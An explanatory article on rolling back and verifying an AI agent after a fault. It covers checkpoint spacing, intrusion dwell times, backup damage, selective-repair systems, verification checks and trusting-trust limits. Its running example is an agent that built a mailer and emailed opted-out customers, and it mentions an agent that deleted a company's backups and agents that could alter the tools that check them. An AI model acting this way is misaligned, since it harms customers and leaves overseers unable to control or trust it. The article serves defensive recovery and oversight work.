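A longer history doesn't necessarily take more checkpoints. An operator with room for 20 could keep all ten from the last day, one from each of the six days before that, and one from each of the four weeks before those. This covers five weeks, whereas the 20 most recent checkpoints would cover two days. But the older checkpoints are a week apart, so rolling back to one of them can discard up to a week of good work that more closely spaced checkpoints would have saved.

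### How long trouble goes unnoticed

Dwell time is how long an intruder goes undetected in a system. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median dwell time in Google's Mandiant investigations in 2025 was 14 days, up from 11. The median was 122 days for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers. A system that saves ten checkpoints a day would need to keep 140 of them to reach back 14 days and 1,220 to reach back 122. Because these figures are medians, each would cover only about half of the corresponding cases.

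Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) gives a much lower median of three days, from 661 cases. The median was two days for customers of the company's monitoring service and five for those who called in its incident-response team. Most of the cases came from organizations with fewer than 1,000 employees, so the two companies probably see different clients and different attacks. Both sets of figures leave out intrusions that nobody has found.

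Neither number carries over directly to agents. Intruders often hide, whereas an agent usually saves its tools in the open. But ransomware is obvious because it locks files and comes with a demand for money, while an agent's email to someone who had opted out may lead only to an annoyed reply.

The operator also has to work out when the trouble began, usually from logs. Kutscher describes a backdoor that went unnoticed for nearly 400 days in organizations that typically keep logs for 90 days, so they could not see how the attackers had got in. Sophos found that some firewalls keep logs for only seven days by default, and a few for 24 hours. An operator with a year of checkpoints and a week of logs may well have a clean checkpoint but be unable to identify it.

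If a fault persists once it appears, the operator can find the last clean checkpoint by testing the middle one, discarding the half that can't contain the fault's starting point, and repeating. With 1,220 checkpoints, this takes at most 11 tests, provided that the test never misses the fault.

The test also has to look for the mailer rather than for wrongly sent emails. The agent wrote the mailer before the first email went to a customer who had opted out. A checkpoint saved between those two events shows no wrongly sent emails, but it already contains the program that will send them.

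### When the checkpoints are damaged

Even a checkpoint that is old enough may be unusable. Veeam's *From Risk to Resilience* (2025) covers 1,300 organizations, 69% of which had suffered a ransomware attack that locked or stole data. Attackers targeted the backups of 89% of organizations (presumably of those attacked) and altered or deleted 34% of the backup stores on average. Kutscher reports the same tactic in 2025, including attackers who deleted backups from cloud storage so that victims had to pay or rebuild.

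Veeam sells backup software, so it has an interest in such findings. A larger survey, Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), suggests that backups still often survive well enough to be useful. Of the organizations whose data attackers had locked, 66% used backups to recover it, up from 54% a year earlier. Many also paid the ransom, and the survey doesn't give the share of backups that attackers damaged.

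An agent can destroy its own checkpoints by accident, much as PocketOS's agent deleted the company's backups. Hermes keeps its checkpoints in a folder on the machine where it runs, and one command clears them all after asking for confirmation. An agent that can run commands on that machine can presumably reach the folder.

The usual protection is immutable storage, where nobody can alter or delete the data for a set time. StorageReview's *Omdia Study Highlights Declining Ransomware Recovery Rates and the Immutability Gap* describes a survey by the analyst firm Omdia, funded by Object First, which makes backup storage. Omdia counted storage as absolutely immutable only if even an administrator could not change it. Of the respondents, 93% considered this essential and 16% said they had it. For an agent, the minimum is a copy of each checkpoint in an account whose credentials the agent never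 receives.

### Going back without losing good work

Every further day of rollback makes it more likely that the restored state is clean, and throws away another day's work. The operator can compare the two. Suppose each day of lost work costs the shop $200 to redo, while restoring a state that already contains the fault would cost $10,000 in further harm. Going back one more day is worthwhile if the chance that the fault began on that day is above

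200 / 10,000 = 2%

With good logs, the operator can roll back to just before the mailer appeared. Without them, a small chance that it appeared on each of many earlier days may justify going back weeks. Organizations also tend to lose more data than they plan for. In the Omdia survey, 76% of respondents said their largest data loss had exceeded their target for acceptable loss of recent data.

Selective repair avoids some of this loss by undoing the unwanted action and its consequences while keeping unrelated work. *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) presented a well-known example called Retro. During normal operation, Retro records a graph of the computer's actions and how they depend on each other, such as which program wrote a file and which programs later read it. When an administrator marks an action as unwanted, Retro rolls back its direct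 effects, then reruns the legitimate actions that the unwanted one had influenced.

Suppose the mailer marks customers as "contacted" in a file of customer records, and an employee later corrects an address in the same file. Restoring the old file would remove the marks but lose the correction. Retro would restore the old file and then repeat the employee's correction, which gives the file that would have existed without the mailer.

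This requires detailed records from before the incident. Retro slowed the test machines by 35% to 127% and produced 4 to 150 gigabytes of logs a day, depending on the workload. The alternative, doing the same work by hand, takes days or weeks and gives no conclusive guarantee that every trace is gone (Kim, 2014, *Automatic intrusion recovery with system-wide history*).

Warp, which Ramesh Chandra and colleagues presented in 2011, does something similar for web applications, but starts from a flaw in the program instead of an attack. The administrator supplies a corrected version of the program, and Warp uses it to repeat the past requests that the correction could affect, then repairs the data wherever the result differs. The administrator therefore doesn't need to know when an attack took place, or whether there was one. University of Washington lecture notes group Retro with systems that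 replay history with some operations removed, and Warp with those that replay it with different code.

Warp's approach would suit the shop if its email software had never checked the opt-out list. Repeating the past requests with the check added would show which thirty customers should not have received the delay notice.

An agent is harder to replay than an ordinary program, however, because its model may not give the same reply to the same input. Selective repair would then replace good work with different work, and a customer might already have acted on the original answer. One remedy is to reuse the recorded reply for every step whose inputs did not change, and call the model again only for the rest.

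Repair also has to follow the consequences from one machine to another. Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich extended Retro to do this in *Recovering from intrusions in distributed systems with DARE*. Their early prototype tracks dependencies across machines, repairs network connections and handles long-running programs. The shop's mail provider presumably doesn't run such a system, so the repair would stop at the shop's own machines.

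### Four ways to check the result

Organizations often don't check that a backup is clean before restoring it to normal service. In Veeam's survey, 28% restored their data to an isolated system and scanned it before using it, while 39% restored straight into normal service, including 8% that had no way to verify the backup beforehand. Another 32% relied on immutable storage, which shows that a backup hasn't changed since it was saved, but not that it was clean at the time.

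A malware scan also has to come after the rollback, and its result should identify the exact files it covered. Wu and colleagues give the example of an agent that removes malware from a project, scans the project and records that it passed. A rollback then restores the infected files but keeps the scan record, so the agent may release the infected version as verified.

An operator can combine four kinds of check.

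| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compare files and other saved state with the checkpoint | The parts compared are the same | Whether the checkpoint was clean, and everything outside those parts |
| Compare behaviour with a clean twin | The two agents act alike on the tasks tried | Other tasks, and any fault the twin shares |
| Probe for the capability | The agent still has it, if a probe succeeds | Whether the agent lacks it, if every probe fails |
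| Watch for recurrence | Whether the fault came back during the watch | Faults that need a situation that did not arise |

Comparing files is quick and exact. Hermes can list the differences between a checkpoint and the current files, and an operator can use the list to choose a checkpoint and then to check the restore. But a comparison can't cover files the checkpoint leaves out, such as those in a nested Git repository. If a checkpoint contains a nested repository, Hermes blocks a full rollback, which is better than reporting a success that might be false.

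The clean twin also has a precedent in security. *Retroactive auditing* (Wang, Zeldovich and Kaashoek, 2012) describes how to look for past break-ins by running two copies of a program, one with a security fix and one without, on inputs recorded during normal use. If the copies behave differently on an input, that input may have been an attack. The operator of an agent could run the restored version and one that never had the mailer on the same recorded requests and compare their behavior.

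Because agents behave partly at random, one run of each is not enough. If the restored agent would misuse email in a fraction p of runs, the chance that n independent runs all look clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault appears in 1% of runs, the chance that 100 runs in a row are all clean is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%. It takes 299 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%. This calculation assumes that the test requests resemble the agent's real work. A fault that appears only after a delivery problem may never show up in a test set of ordinary questions about orders.

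The operator can probe for such situations by asking the agent to notify many customers, describing a delivery problem without suggesting what to do, or giving it old logs to see whether it can reconstruct the mailer. Varied probes matter because an agent that passes one question may reveal the item in answer to another, as the tests of forgetting in live sessions showed.

If the agent sends mail during a probe, it may have loaded a surviving copy of the mailer or written a new one. Only a surviving copy means that the clean-up missed something, and the record of which files the agent opened should help show which happened. Probing can also bring the tool back, since an agent that writes a mailer during the test may save it. It is safer to probe a copy of the agent connected to a dummy mail service, then discard that copy.

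Watching the agent in normal use covers situations that the operator didn't think of, but it takes time. If delivery problems occur at random, once every 60 days on average, the chance that a 30-day watch includes none is e^(−30/60) ≈ 61%. Attackers returned to some hijacked websites within weeks of the sites passing a clean-up check. The best place to watch is the mail service, where a burst of messages is visible regardless of which program sent it.

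### When the checker is compromised

All four checks rely on software that reports accurately. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed how this can fail in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler turns the source code people write into a program a computer can run. Thompson described a compiler that added a backdoor to the Unix login program whenever it compiled that program, and that passed the same behaviour on to new versions of itself. The source code of both programs was clean, so someone could read all of it and find nothing wrong.

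A checking program can give false results even if its own code is correct. If the agent could change the system's file-listing command, or a library that the checker uses, the checker may never receive the name of the file it is looking for. A careless change to the harness could have the same effect, even if the agent isn't hostile. The operator should build the checker on another machine, with tools the agent has never been able to alter, and run it on a copy of the agent's storage.

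Hidden changes like the one in Thompson's example can sometimes be detected, and the example doesn't show that they are common. David Wheeler later developed a test that uses a second, unrelated compiler. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the output with the suspect compiler bit by bit. If compiling always gives the same output for the same input, a match rules out a hidden change unless the second compiler contains a matching one. For the same reason, it is better to check an agent with two tools of different origin than to run one tool twice.

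### Why no checker is perfect

Even a trustworthy checker can't be right about every program. Fred Cohen proved this for viruses in his 1987 journal paper *Computer Viruses*. He defined a virus as a program that can change other programs to include a possibly altered copy of itself.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a detector D always correctly decides whether a program is a virus. Let P be a program that runs D on itself. If D classifies P as a virus, P does nothing, so it is not a virus. If D classifies P as harmless, P spreads. D is wrong in both cases, so no such detector can exist.

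The result rules out only a procedure that always finishes and gives the right answer for every possible program. A particular virus may still be detectable, and a particular program may still be provably harmless. A detector can also catch every virus if false alarms are allowed, in the extreme case by rejecting all programs. The proof concerns only detection, so an operator can still erase a system and reinstall it.

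A more general result, which Henry Rice published in 1953, implies that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether that program would ever email customers in bulk. The shop can avoid the question by running a saved program only if it exactly matches a copy that staff have approved. This check always finishes, but it also blocks harmless programs that nobody has reviewed yet.
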